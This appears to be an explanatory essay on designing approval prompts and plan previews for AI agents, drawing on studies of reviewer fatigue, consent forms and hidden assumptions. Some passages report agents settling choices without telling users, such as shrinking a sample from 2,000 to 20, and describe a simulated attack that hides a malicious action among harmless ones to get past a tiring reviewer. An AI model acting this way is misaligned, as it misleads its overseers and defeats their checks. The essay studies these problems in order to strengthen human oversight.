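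The rule has the same form as one that engineers use to decide how often a long computation should save its progress. Saving takes time, but saving less often means losing more work when the computer fails. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) gives J. W. Young's original formula.

The formula has a 2 in it because the agent redoes only the steps after the error. If it has to redo every step since the last check, the best gap between checks shrinks to about √(c / (p × r)), or between four and five steps in this example. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this version in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, using GPT-6 Astra on chains of arithmetic. They set three different values for the burden of a check, and each time the predicted gap gave the lowest total burden of the gaps they tried. But a program did the checking, and it never missed an error.

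### When the check misses the error

People do miss errors, even when they are looking for them. In 5 of the 40 trials in Zhou and colleagues' first study, participants failed to identify a mistake the agent had made. An error that gets past one check carries on to the next, and the agent has more to redo when somebody finds it. If each check finds an existing error with probability d, and every check is an independent chance to find it, the best gap becomes:

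```
best k = √(c / (p × r × (1/d − 1/2)))
```

If checks find every error (d = 1), this is the earlier formula, and the best gap is still about six steps. The best gap falls to about four steps if checks find 60% of errors, and to about two at the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers achieved. This suggests that people who miss more errors should check more often.

That conclusion is unreliable because the formula treats d as fixed. If frequent checks make people pay less attention, shortening the gap between checks will lower d. The checks are also unlikely to be independent, since someone who overlooks a wrong date once may well overlook it again. The calculation includes only time, so it leaves out the harm from errors that the final check misses and nobody corrects. At a detection rate of 60%, four in ten of the errors that reach the final check would remain in the finished work.

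A second, independent check can help. Zhao and colleagues show that each extra check multiplies the odds that an accepted result is wrong by:

```
share of wrong results accepted / share of right results accepted
```

In Yan's study, people who approved every action accepted 40% of the overreach and 94% of the required actions, a ratio of about 0.43. If 2% of results were wrong, one check of that quality would reduce the share to about 0.9%, and a second would reduce it to about 0.4% if it were independent of the first. But two tired colleagues looking at the same unreadable command wouldn't be independent. Anthropic's testers and its automated check weren't either, since the testers did worst on the commands that the automated check missed.

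Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens when reviewers tire. A model scored 125 possible actions for risk to determine which to send to a simulated reviewer, who was perfectly reliable for the first 25 and then steadily less so. When the reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64%, 42% did. In a simulated attack, a guard that asked for approval of most routine actions let a malicious action through 40% of the time when the attacker hid it among 50 harmless ones. A guard that asked about only a quarter of routine actions let none through.

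These results depend on Turan's assumption that attention runs out, so they don't measure how quickly real people tire. Under that assumption, asking about every action can be less safe than asking selectively, even if every prompt concerns a genuine action and the reviewer makes no mistakes at first.

The square-root rule doesn't apply to irreversible actions, because the agent can't undo them and try again. It has to ask before it sends an email or permanently deletes a file, however rarely it makes mistakes. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for such high-stakes actions. The accounting firm's manager could look over the holding folder at intervals and get permission prompts only for emails and permanent deletions.

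Restricting where an agent can act also reduces the number of prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites a figure from Anthropic that Claude Code showed 84% fewer prompts when it could act freely inside a sandbox, an area that software walls off from the rest of the computer. The sandbox protects the user only if someone has set its boundary correctly. If the firm's sandbox included the live client folder, the agent could delete the Ostrow lease without asking the manager.

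## Choosing length, technical detail and layout

The designer of an agent that asks for approval has to decide how much the person will read, how technical the wording will be and how to arrange it on the screen. These choices are separate. For example, the command `find Clients -type f -mtime +1095 -delete` is short but technical, while a list of 1,840 file names is long but requires no technical knowledge to read. The evidence is most direct on technical detail. It is weaker on length, because no published experiment seems to have varied the length of an agent's plan.

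### How long a plan should be

A plan of 40 steps with 15 words each is 600 words long and takes two and a half minutes to read at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute. If the reader also stops at every fourth step for ten seconds to compare it with the request, the total is just over four minutes. The accounting firm's diff would take much longer. At one second a line, its 2,083 lines would take about 35 minutes.

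Shortening a plan saves time but may remove the detail that would reveal a flaw. He and colleagues did not resolve this trade-off in their study, so designers have to look for evidence elsewhere.

The most closely related randomised trials come from medical research, where people read a consent form before joining a study. Like a preview, a consent form describes what will happen and asks for agreement beforehand. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026), 334 US adults each received one of three forms describing the same stroke-prevention trial. They imagined they were considering joining, then answered 14 questions from memory.

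| Form | Words | School grade of the wording | Correct answers | Felt well informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 7,080 | 10.7 | 65.7% | 93.2% |
| Medium | 3,941 | 6.0 | 79.3% | 96.2% |
| Short | 1,376 | 5.3 | 69.3% | 95.9% |

The medium form did best, but length alone may not explain its lead over the long form, because the medium form also had tables, timelines and simpler words. Comparing the medium and short forms gives better evidence about length, since both used simple wording and tables. Comprehension fell by ten percentage points when the medium form was cut by nearly two-thirds.

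Almost everyone felt well informed, including readers of the long form, who got a third of the questions wrong. A designer therefore can't find the right length by asking users whether a preview told them enough.

A larger trial found no effect of length. *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* (Grady, Touloumi and colleagues, 2017) studied 4,229 people joining a real HIV trial at 154 sites. Half the sites used a form of 5,927 words and half used one of 1,821 words. With the long form, 82.0% of people understood that chance would decide their treatment, compared with 80.2% with the short form. The median score was 13 out of 16 with both.

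The two trials' results are compatible if simple wording matters more for comprehension than a low word count. Grady and colleagues cut the words by 69% but lowered the reading level by only about one school grade, and comprehension stayed the same. Emanuel's medium form had 44% fewer words and a reading level almost five grades lower, and comprehension rose. However, Grady's participants talked to trial staff, who may have explained whatever the form left unclear, whereas someone approving an agent's plan often has nobody to ask except the agent.

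Consent forms are many times longer than most plans, and both trials tested whether people understood a correct document. Someone reviewing a plan also has to notice when it is wrong. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that task by asking 24 people to judge 15 AI-written answers to reasoning questions. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, and seven reached a wrong conclusion. People caught an estimated 25% of the wrong answers when they were short, 54% when they were of medium length and 31% when they were long.

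This evidence is too weak to justify aiming for medium-length plans. Each length came with different questions, and there were only seven wrong answers across the three lengths, an average of just over two each. The medium-length answers may have contained more obvious mistakes. The margins of error also overlap, at 13% to 42% for short answers and 36% to 71% for medium ones.

Research on code review is more relevant to long diffs. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) analysed 330,343 code changes from 182 open-source projects. With each extra file in a change, the odds that any particular file received a comment fell by about 8.7%. At that rate, ten extra files would cut the odds by about 60%. Comments don't measure attention directly, since reviewers may have read some files without commenting, but we would expect this pattern if people spread a fixed amount of effort over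 more files.

Smaller changes weren't reliably safer, though. In changes of two or three files, about 60% of the files later needed a bug fix. The share was roughly the same in changes of more than 20 files, but only 35% in changes of ten files. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a very small change may not give the reviewer enough context. They don't recommend ten files as a target. Such a target would be unjustified, because the overall relationship was weak and projects may differ in both the size of their changes and the number of their bugs.

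The order of the files may matter too. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment with 106 people in which reviewers were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last. The difference in real projects was much smaller, with 56.7% of files in first position later needing a fix, against 61.5% of those in thirtieth position. But reordering takes little effort, and the usual alphabetical order has few advantages. In the firm's diff, it puts Harlow's files above Ostrow's only because of the clients' names. The software could instead start with the files that somebody opened last month.

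A designer can also divide a long preview into parts. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) gave 28 developers about 100 lines of changed code for a computer game, with three planted defects. Half reviewed all the code together. The others reviewed it as two separate changes, one adding behaviour for an enemy and one reorganising existing code. Dividing the code cut false alarms from six to one. Developers who reviewed the divided code found 17 of a possible 42 defects, compared with 20 in the other group, a difference small enough to be chance.

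Grouping the steps of an agent's plan by purpose therefore makes sense, because the manager can then judge the deletions separately from the email. The manager will probably raise fewer mistaken objections, but may not find more of the plan's real mistakes.

When a plan is too long, the designer should cut repetition and jargon before cutting facts, because readers are poor at noticing omissions. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports a low detection rate for missing steps in AI-written reasoning, perhaps because people fill the gaps without realising it. A manager who expects the agent to archive files before deleting them may not notice that a shortened plan leaves out that step.

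### Commands, summaries and consequences

An agent could describe the same deletion in three ways:

```
Command:      find Clients -type f -mtime +1095 -delete
Summary:      Delete old client files
Consequence:  Permanently deletes 1,840 files; 1,628 have no other copy
```

The command is exact, and a programmer who reads it may object to its rule for selecting files. But even a programmer can't tell how many files it will select, and the firm's manager can't read the command at all.

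Anyone can read the summary, but it is the least useful of the three for a careful reviewer because it contains almost nothing to check.

The manager can see from the consequence what the firm stands to lose. The consequence leaves out the file names and the rule that selected them, so a programmer who wants to know why the agent chose these files still needs the command. Yan's four categories for standing rules, from spending money to reading private information, are a good checklist of consequences to state.

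Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much such differences matter in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Eighty volunteers each used one of four approval screens to judge 12 actions, half of which broke a restriction set by the user. In the paper's main example, the user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The user has approved the auditor and the file name looks harmless, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows several steps earlier.

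One screen gave a short description of the action. Another added the exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient. A third also showed the user's original restriction and a full log of what the agent had done. The last screen contained the same facts as the log but combined them to state the consequence: the agent would send the auditor an attachment that came from raw invoice rows.

| Screen | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Comprehension | Median time |
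|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The full log cut unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points compared with the short description. The log screen also included a reminder of the restriction, which may have caused much of the reduction.

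The benefit of the consequence statement itself is less certain. After statistical adjustment, people who saw it approved unsafe actions 7.9 percentage points less often than people who saw the log, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points less to 3.8 points more. They were also about five seconds faster, so a designer loses little by using it.

People took about 17 seconds longer per decision with the consequence screen than with the short description. The extra time is reasonable for checking a permanent deletion, but over a hundred routine prompts it would add almost half an hour, and people would probably start skimming.

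The statement didn't help when the violation depended on links between several earlier steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such actions with the log and 7 of 30 with the statement. One sentence may be too short to explain how the agent copied, merged and renamed a file before sending it.

Real statements won't always be correct, but all the ones in this experiment were, so it can't show how many people would catch a false one. Hossain and colleagues separately tested the software that tracks where files come from. It raised an alert for 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported that it lacked evidence for the other six. A designer should show a lack of evidence as "unknown", because a manager could easily assume that no alert means no violation.

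Showing the agent's reasons for each step may lead people to trust it when it is wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations on people who could not check an AI's answer directly. The model's reasoning, a summary of that reasoning and an explanation written afterwards could all make wrong answers harder to detect. People placed the least false trust in answers when they saw arguments both for and against them, and they still detected errors well. If the firm's agent explains why a file seems safe to delete, it should probably also give the best reason for keeping it.

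Diffs create a similar problem when an agent changes a rule instead of a file. Suppose the manager objects to the firm's rule, and the agent proposes to select files by when someone last opened them. A programmer's diff would look like this:

```
- find Clients -type f -mtime +1095 -delete
+ find Clients -type f -atime +1095 -delete
```

Only one letter has changed, and the manager has no way of knowing what difference it makes. A diff of the effects would be much easier to judge:

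```
No longer deleted:  604 files, including Ostrow/2021/lease-signed.pdf
Newly deleted:       12 files that a program updates but nobody opens
```

The diff of effects is probably a better choice for someone who can't read commands. This is an inference from the results of Hossain and colleagues, who didn't test diffs or compare programmers with other people.

A direct question may work better than either diff. In the spreadsheet study by Kumar and colleagues, participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 clarifying questions, but hardly any edited the plan. The manager might miss a bad rule in a command but could easily answer "Should I keep old files that someone has opened recently?"

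### Why people may prefer a layout that hides errors

People don't necessarily find the most errors in the layout they like best. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked 50 people to look for planted errors in an AI's answers to arithmetic, factual and logic questions. Each person saw answers to the same question in six formats, some with an error and some without. The table shows false alarms as a share of the correct answers.

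| Format | Preferred by | Errors located | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Steps that agree with most of several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan first, then the solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Ordered sub-questions | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template, then the solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

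The plan-first format was the most popular, but readers located only 57.1% of its errors, compared with 95.5% in plain step-by-step text. They also raised more false alarms. Structure alone doesn't seem to explain the missed errors, since readers located 90.5% of errors in the format that used ordered sub-questions. That format puts each sub-question next to its answer, while the plan-first format separates each step's purpose from the work itself. This might explain the gap, though Lim and colleagues didn't test it.

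The experiment is weak evidence against having agents show their plans. Its "plans" came with worked solutions to puzzles, while an agent's plan proposes actions that haven't happened. The answers averaged about four steps, and all the participants came from classes at one university.

The plan-first and plain-text formats also had only six flawed answers each. The researchers planted the errors separately in each format, so the errors in the plan-first answers may have been harder to see. Each person judged each format once in this part of the study, so the false alarm rates of 19.2% and 7.7% probably represent about five and two people out of 26. The difference in located errors is much larger and harder to dismiss as chance.

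Adding a diagram helped people check an agent's finished work in one study. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, built a tool that turns the record of an agent's completed task into a workflow diagram, with a box for each operation and lines showing where the data went. Twenty regular users of AI agents judged whether an agent had done its tasks correctly. They were right in 15 of 23 sessions with both the diagram and the chat, and in 7 of 23 with only the chat.

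The advantage depended on the kind of error:

| What went wrong | Correct judgements with chat alone | With workflow and chat |
|---|---|---|
| The agent treated a fictional place as part of Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Two groups of news articles went to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The agent never made a separate list of non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent added old customer reviews along with new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

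The workflow helped most when an error appeared in it as a wrong or missing line. One participant noticed two branches where the task needed three and said, "There should be a third branch." But no diagram of the agent's steps could show that a place in a job applicant's CV was fictional.

This may also explain why the two studies' results differ. Lim and colleagues planted wrong calculations and false premises inside individual steps. Plain text makes such details easy to follow, while a diagram shows how steps connect. If the firm's agent forgot to archive files before deleting them, the manager might well notice the gap in a diagram. If the agent used a bad definition of "old", a box labelled "Delete old files" would hide it. Designers also use flowcharts and written specifications to expose such assumptions, but Wu and colleagues didn't compare designs of that kind.

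The score of 15 out of 23 probably overstates how much the workflow helped. People who had it also had more information, so the benefit may not have come from the layout. Every session contained an error, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 23 out of 23. The study therefore can't show whether the workflow made people more accurate or only more suspicious. People did understand the work better with the workflow, answering 82% of questions about the process correctly on average, compared with 57% without it.

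Participants also needed more than the diagram. In the two sessions where they checked only the workflow, they judged the work wrongly. They were right in 11 of the 13 sessions where they compared the workflow, the output and other evidence such as the original request, though more careful people may have been more likely to make these comparisons. Someone reviewing a plan has no output to check yet, but the designer can still show the user's request next to the plan, as Hossain's two most successful screens did.

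### A short summary that opens onto exact detail

A manager and a programmer need different details, so a designer can show a short summary and let each reader expand what they want. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) recommends a similar layout that shows milestones and collapses routine actions. It bases this on problems users had with existing agents, not on a test of the layout.

US research rules introduced in 2018 require consent forms to begin with a short summary of the key information, but *Assessing the Usability of a Novel Toolkit* notes that there is little evidence on how best to use one. Emanuel and colleagues point out that people who get a summary along with the full form routinely ignore the full form. Designers of plan previews should expect the same of any details that users must click a button to see, so the summary itself has to include whatever might make a sensible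 person refuse.

For the shared folder, the agent's software could show this:

```
You asked:  "Clear the old client files out of the shared folder."

DELETE      1,840 files in 46 client folders         [show files]
            1,628 of them have no other copy         [show files]
            37 were opened in the last month         [show files]
RULE        "Old" means unchanged for three years    [show command]
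EMAIL       14 people, 2 of them outside the firm    [show email]
```

The manager can read this in about 15 seconds. It repeats the request, puts the deletions first, and states the rule in ordinary words. The counts should come from a dry run and the recipients from the actual email.

The line about the 37 recently opened files gives the manager a list short enough to read. If someone at the firm has opened the Ostrow lease because of the dispute, the manager will find it among 37 names instead of somewhere in 2,083 lines. If nobody has opened it, the summary won't help, and the manager will have to search the full list for Ostrow.

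The same summary would be a poor starting point for a programmer who maintains the firm's clean-up script. That person needs to see the command from the start, with the number of files it selects beside it.

A 40-step plan can follow the same pattern, with its steps grouped under eight headings of 15 words each. The headings take about half a minute to read, and the reader can open any of them to see the steps beneath. Steps that spend money, or that send or permanently delete something, should stay visible even when the rest of their group is closed.

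## Showing the assumptions and choices a plan leaves out

Suppose a teacher asks an agent what aquarium tickets will cost for 50 children aged 7 to 9 and 6 adults. The agent finds a price, the teacher checks it against the aquarium's website, and the agent buys the tickets. When the class arrives, the aquarium charges extra because the agent had assumed that every child lived in the state. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that an answer can be correct for the request as worded and still wrong for the person who made it.

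A plan might not have helped. "Look up the ticket price on the aquarium's website" is a sensible step, and nothing in it suggests that residents pay less. The teacher had mentioned the children's ages because youth tickets often cost less, but had no reason to think about where the children lived.

Even a choice that appears in a plan can be hard to recognise as one. Leth (2026), in *The model will hand you a confident plan for anything*, complains that a considered choice and an arbitrary one "arrive in the same tone of voice". Leth, a software developer, was building an app when Claude Code proposed keeping the user's list of categories in the app's settings. Leth had built apps that sync, and so knew to ask what would happen if the user had two devices. Settings don't sync, so the list would not have reached the second device. A reader without that experience would have seen only a reasonable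 step.

Other choices come up only after the agent has started. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers who give agents long research jobs. The researchers' written plans left open which directions to pursue and how to resolve ambiguities, and the agents often settled these points without telling them. One researcher found out by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 instead of 2,000. Checking that an agent followed the plan doesn't catch choices the plan never mentioned. Another researcher did this check and the agent passed, but the researcher then discovered an error in how it had carried out the work.

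Better models will guess more of these details correctly. In *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026), the best of 16 models passed only 48.3% of 205 scenarios that tested requirements users leave unsaid. That was in February 2026, and current models may well do better, though not on facts they can't access, such as where the children live.

### Three studies of people checking a web agent

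In an earlier project, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves and could edit its plan. In one task, they had to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington state. Only two people noticed this, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

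The agent seems to have based its assumption about residency on the layout of each website, not on anything about the family. On the aquarium's site, where residents have to tick a box, it consistently assumed that the user was not a resident. On the Seattle Children's Museum's site, which shows all its prices on one page, it consistently assumed that the user was a resident.

People who noticed a hidden choice didn't always agree on how to make it. The aquarium's prices vary by day. Of three participants who noticed this, one wanted to use the average price, another the highest price and the third only weekend prices, so no default would have suited all of them.

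In the second study, participants judged whether finished answers were correct. Eight of the 12 had also taken part in the first study. They saw three kinds of summary, each with a different set of tasks:

| Summary | What it showed | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Time per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
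| Citations | A short justification linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | What the answer had to satisfy, and the choices the agent had made | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

The list of requirements and assumptions did best, but its lead over the flowchart was only 15 judgements to 9, out of 23 each. Each summary came with only two wrong answers, so the flowchart may have had harder ones. People also spent the longest on wrong answers when they had the list.

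People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." Accepting an AI's work when one should have rejected it is called overreliance. A reasonable process is weak evidence of a right answer, because the agent may have made a mistake in carrying out one step or chosen wrongly between two equally sensible steps.

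The flowchart emphasised the process most and had the lowest error detection rate. Readers also missed many errors in the plan-first format that Lim and colleagues tested. A written plan consists almost entirely of process, so people who review one are probably at least as likely to miss errors. But participants also used the process to find errors, and some felt lost when the list separated an answer from the steps behind it.

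The third study therefore combined the two. Twelve new participants judged some answers using Magentic-UI's ordinary record of its actions, and others using a version that added requirements and assumptions, each linked to the relevant evidence. A green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross showed whether the agent had met each requirement.

When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new version and 271 with the ordinary record. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% with the new version and 73% with the ordinary record. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either version, and that the small gain came from right answers, of which they rejected two with the ordinary record and none with the new version.

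The new version also made people more confident in their mistakes. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6 with the old version. The researchers suspect the green ticks caused the increase. They had prepared the lists by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. A designer can avoid this by reserving ticks for requirements that separate software has checked.

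Each study had only 12 participants, so the results are suggestive at best. In the second and third studies, participants reviewed finished work, so any lesson for previews is an inference. When someone reads a preview, the agent may not yet have reached the page where it has to make a choice. But changing an assumption before the run takes much less effort than repeating the work.

### Decision cards while the agent works

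Some tools show hidden choices during the run. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes Sidecar, a panel beside an agent's chat window. While the agent works, a second model reads the request, the agent's record and the partly finished result, then shows "decision cards" that name choices the request left open. If the user asked for an app to organise a shared meal, for example, a card might point out the formula the agent chose for the number of dishes. Other cards suggest ideas to explore. The user can discuss any card in the panel without interrupting the agent.

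Sixteen people each did one task with Sidecar and a similar one without it. Half of them made short videos and half built small web tools. The ratings are medians on a seven-point scale:

| Measure | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Considered alternatives they wouldn't have thought of | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Noticed choices they had not asked for | 5.0 | 6.0 |
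| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The measure in the third row is closest to what decision cards are for, and the difference there is small enough to be due to chance. In interviews, though, six participants described finding a decision they didn't want while the agent was still working, and one interrupted the run because of such a decision.

The experiment can't show how much the decision cards contributed, because participants got the cards, suggestions and chat together. The doubling of mental demand could have come from any of them. Participants said they welcomed thinking about the task itself but also spent effort working out how the suggestions related to it.

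Readers may care about different choices. A designer who didn't write code didn't find a card about an algorithm useful and would rather have known where the agent got its spacing and font. Participants opened only 45 of the 112 cards, although they could read a card's short text without opening it.

Sidecar shows a choice after the agent has made it, which is fine for a draft video but too late for an email that has been sent. A preview could use the same kind of card if the software took the choices from the plan or from a run on a copy.

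### Showing other results the agent could have reached

A plan can name an assumption without showing whether it matters. The teacher might read "assumes state residents" and not know that the price depends on it. *Agentic Path Maps* therefore proposes showing the results of several reasonable choices side by side.

The researchers tested this on data analysis, where equally defensible methods can give opposite results. They recruited 48 people with some statistical knowledge and gave them two questions, including whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. Each question had nine analyses based on choices that experts considered defensible, and the results ranged from positive to negative. Each participant saw a single analysis for one question and either three or nine for the other. The single analysis was always one of the two most extreme.

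Participants stated their belief before and after seeing the results. The main measure was how far they moved towards an extreme result:

```
weight of advice = (belief after − belief before) / (result shown − belief before)
```

Someone who first guesses 2, sees a result of 10 and moves to 8 has moved 6 of the 8 points toward that result, giving it a weight of 0.75. Showing several analyses lowered the weight by an estimated 0.28, which would leave that person at about 5.8 instead of 8. People's final beliefs were also closer to the middle of the nine results.

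These gains took time and effort. People spent about 138 seconds longer on the display with several analyses, and rated the material more complex and its presentation harder to follow. Showing nine analyses had little clear advantage over showing three. When the researchers asked participants what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific alternative, so designers can't expect reviewers to come up with alternatives themselves.

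The benefit is probably smaller in ordinary use, where an agent's single answer won't always be extreme. Choosing three good alternatives is also harder than it was in the experiment, where the researchers could pick the lowest, middle and highest results only because they already had all nine. Participants had no personal stake in the questions, so the study doesn't show that people choose the option that suits them best.

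The aquarium example suggests that such a display belongs in the preview of the purchase. Looking up prices is harmless, so before buying anything, the agent can find both the resident and non-resident prices and show them as alternatives.

Suh and colleagues' Atlas draws a finished research run as a tree of the paths the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out. Fourteen researchers gave it a median of 6.0 out of 7 for making the agent's decisions clear, compared with 3.8 for an ordinary chat log that contained the same paths. They also rated their workload lower with Atlas, at 8.8 on a 20-point scale compared with 12.0 for the log, whereas Sidecar and the path maps demanded more effort. One likely reason is that Atlas replaced a long log people would otherwise have had to search, while the other two gave them more to consider. But these are people's own ratings, and the Magentic-UI studies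 show that a display can raise confidence without helping people find more errors.

### Too many choices to show

An agent makes so many small choices that listing them all would produce another document that people are unlikely to read. In the Atlas study, the agent postponed or ruled out an average of about 28 options per run. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect that asking about every choice would overburden users. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which analysed 700 software tasks with missing details, warns that extra questions can also fill the agent's context with irrelevant information.

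The designer therefore has to decide which choices to show, and one way is to rank them by their effect on the outcome. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed details from well-specified tasks to see how agents coped. A model first scored each detail as 0, 0.5 or 1 on two questions: whether the task would fail without it (criticality), and whether an agent could infer it (guessability). The ranking is:

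```
priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)
```

A detail scores 1 if it is essential and impossible to guess, and 0 if it is unimportant or obvious. The weakness is that a model assigns the scores and can misjudge what is obvious. If it treats "old" as obviously meaning "not recently changed", it will rate that meaning as easy to guess and leave it off the list.

For each detail, the researchers ran agents several times without it. They called a missing detail critical if every run failed, divergent if the results varied, and benign if the agents reliably filled it in. They also found that vague wording could be worse than omitting a detail entirely. When a phrase such as "the file" replaced a specific name, agents often made a confident wrong assumption, but they sometimes recognised a complete omission more easily.

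A designer can also use repeated runs, by having the agent plan the same job five times and showing the user where the plans differ. This will miss choices the agent makes the same way every time. For example, the agent consistently treated aquarium visitors as non-residents, so five runs would have agreed on the wrong price. Unlike a designer, the researchers knew the right answers, so they could detect such errors.

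An agent can avoid some of this by asking a few questions before it plans. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes that an agent ask only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and improve what it does next. The spreadsheet users in Kumar and colleagues' study answered nearly all the questions they got, so people are likely to answer a short list.

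*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant study because its participants made choices before the agent did the work. Aporia is a programming assistant that asks yes-or-no questions, five at a time. For a website that manages academic papers, it might ask whether to hide reviewers' names from authors. It keeps the answers in a list that the user can edit, and writes tests to check that the finished code matches them.

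Fourteen programmers did one task with Aporia and another with Claude Code, which mostly wrote plans and only occasionally asked questions. Afterwards, without looking at the code, they described the rules their program followed. The code contradicted 4.7% of the rules they described after using Aporia and 12.1% after using Claude Code. Each person described about 11 rules, so they made about one mistake for every two people with Aporia and a little over one mistake each with Claude Code.

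People made about three times as many decisions with Aporia but reported no significant difference in workload. Four of the 14 programmers found some of its questions irrelevant. One participant said of the program built with Claude Code, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan." The sample was small, and the saved list and the tests may have helped as much as the questions. The study is still better evidence than ratings of how well people felt they understood, because the researchers compared what people believed the code did with what it actually did.

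A preview can also limit the list by showing only the choices that change the result. If residents and non-residents paid the same price, the teacher would have no reason to read about residency. For file operations, ordinary software can often check this with little computation by counting the files each version of a rule would select.

### The hidden choices in the shared folder

The accounting firm's manager asked the agent to "clear the old client files out of the shared folder". Using the *LHAW* formula with invented scores, a designer might rank the choices this leaves open as follows:

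| Choice | Criticality | Guessability | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which files are old | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Whether to delete or move them | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Which files are important enough to archive | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Whether to email anyone about it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| What to call the archive folder | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The agent should still ask first whether to delete or move the files. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that a question can be valuable because its answer makes later questions useful. If the manager wants the files moved, the agent no longer has to ask which are important enough to archive, and a poor definition of "old" does much less harm because somebody can move the files back.

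The word "old" then needs more than a yes-or-no question, because the phrase "old client files" is ambiguous. It could mean old files about clients, or any files about old clients. The agent can run a harmless search for each meaning and show the results before it writes a plan:

```
1. What should happen to the old files?
      [Move to the archive]     [Delete]

2. Which files are old?
      Unchanged for three years            1,840 files
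      Not opened for three years           1,248 files
      Any file about a former client         690 files
```

The counts show the manager that the choice matters, and three options are few enough to compare. The manager also doesn't have to remember the Ostrow lease. Someone has opened it within the past three years, so the second option keeps it in the folder.

The agent doesn't need to mention the email until the summary, where the manager will see the recipients before the agent sends anything. The name of the archive folder only needs to appear if the manager opens the details.

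This short list still omits a legal risk. Many countries require accountants to keep certain client records for five years or more, so deleting files after three could break the law under any of these definitions. The software can list only the choices it identifies, and the manager might not think of this one either. Two participants in the last of the Magentic-UI studies worried about such omissions when they saw a list with few or no assumptions. The firm would do better to record its retention periods as a fixed requirement and have ordinary software check every proposed deletion against them.

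## Whether approving a preview is informed consent or only a record of approval

The accounting firm's manager has read the agent's summary and pressed "approve". If a client later asks for a document that no longer exists, the firm can produce a log showing that the manager agreed to the deletion, but not whether the manager knew that nobody could restore the file. Hospitals have the same problem with consent forms, which patients can sign without understanding, and writers on medical ethics have thought carefully about what a signature doesn't show.

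### Two meanings of informed consent

Accounts of informed consent usually list five elements: the doctor discloses the relevant information, and the patient understands it, acts voluntarily, is competent to decide, and consents. In the chapter *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) argue that people use "informed consent" to mean two different things.

Informed consent has two meanings. The first is autonomous authorisation, in which a patient intentionally authorises a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and without substantial control by others. The second is consent that satisfies an institution's rules, whatever the patient was thinking. Hospitals and courts rely on rules because they can check a signature much more easily than a state of mind.

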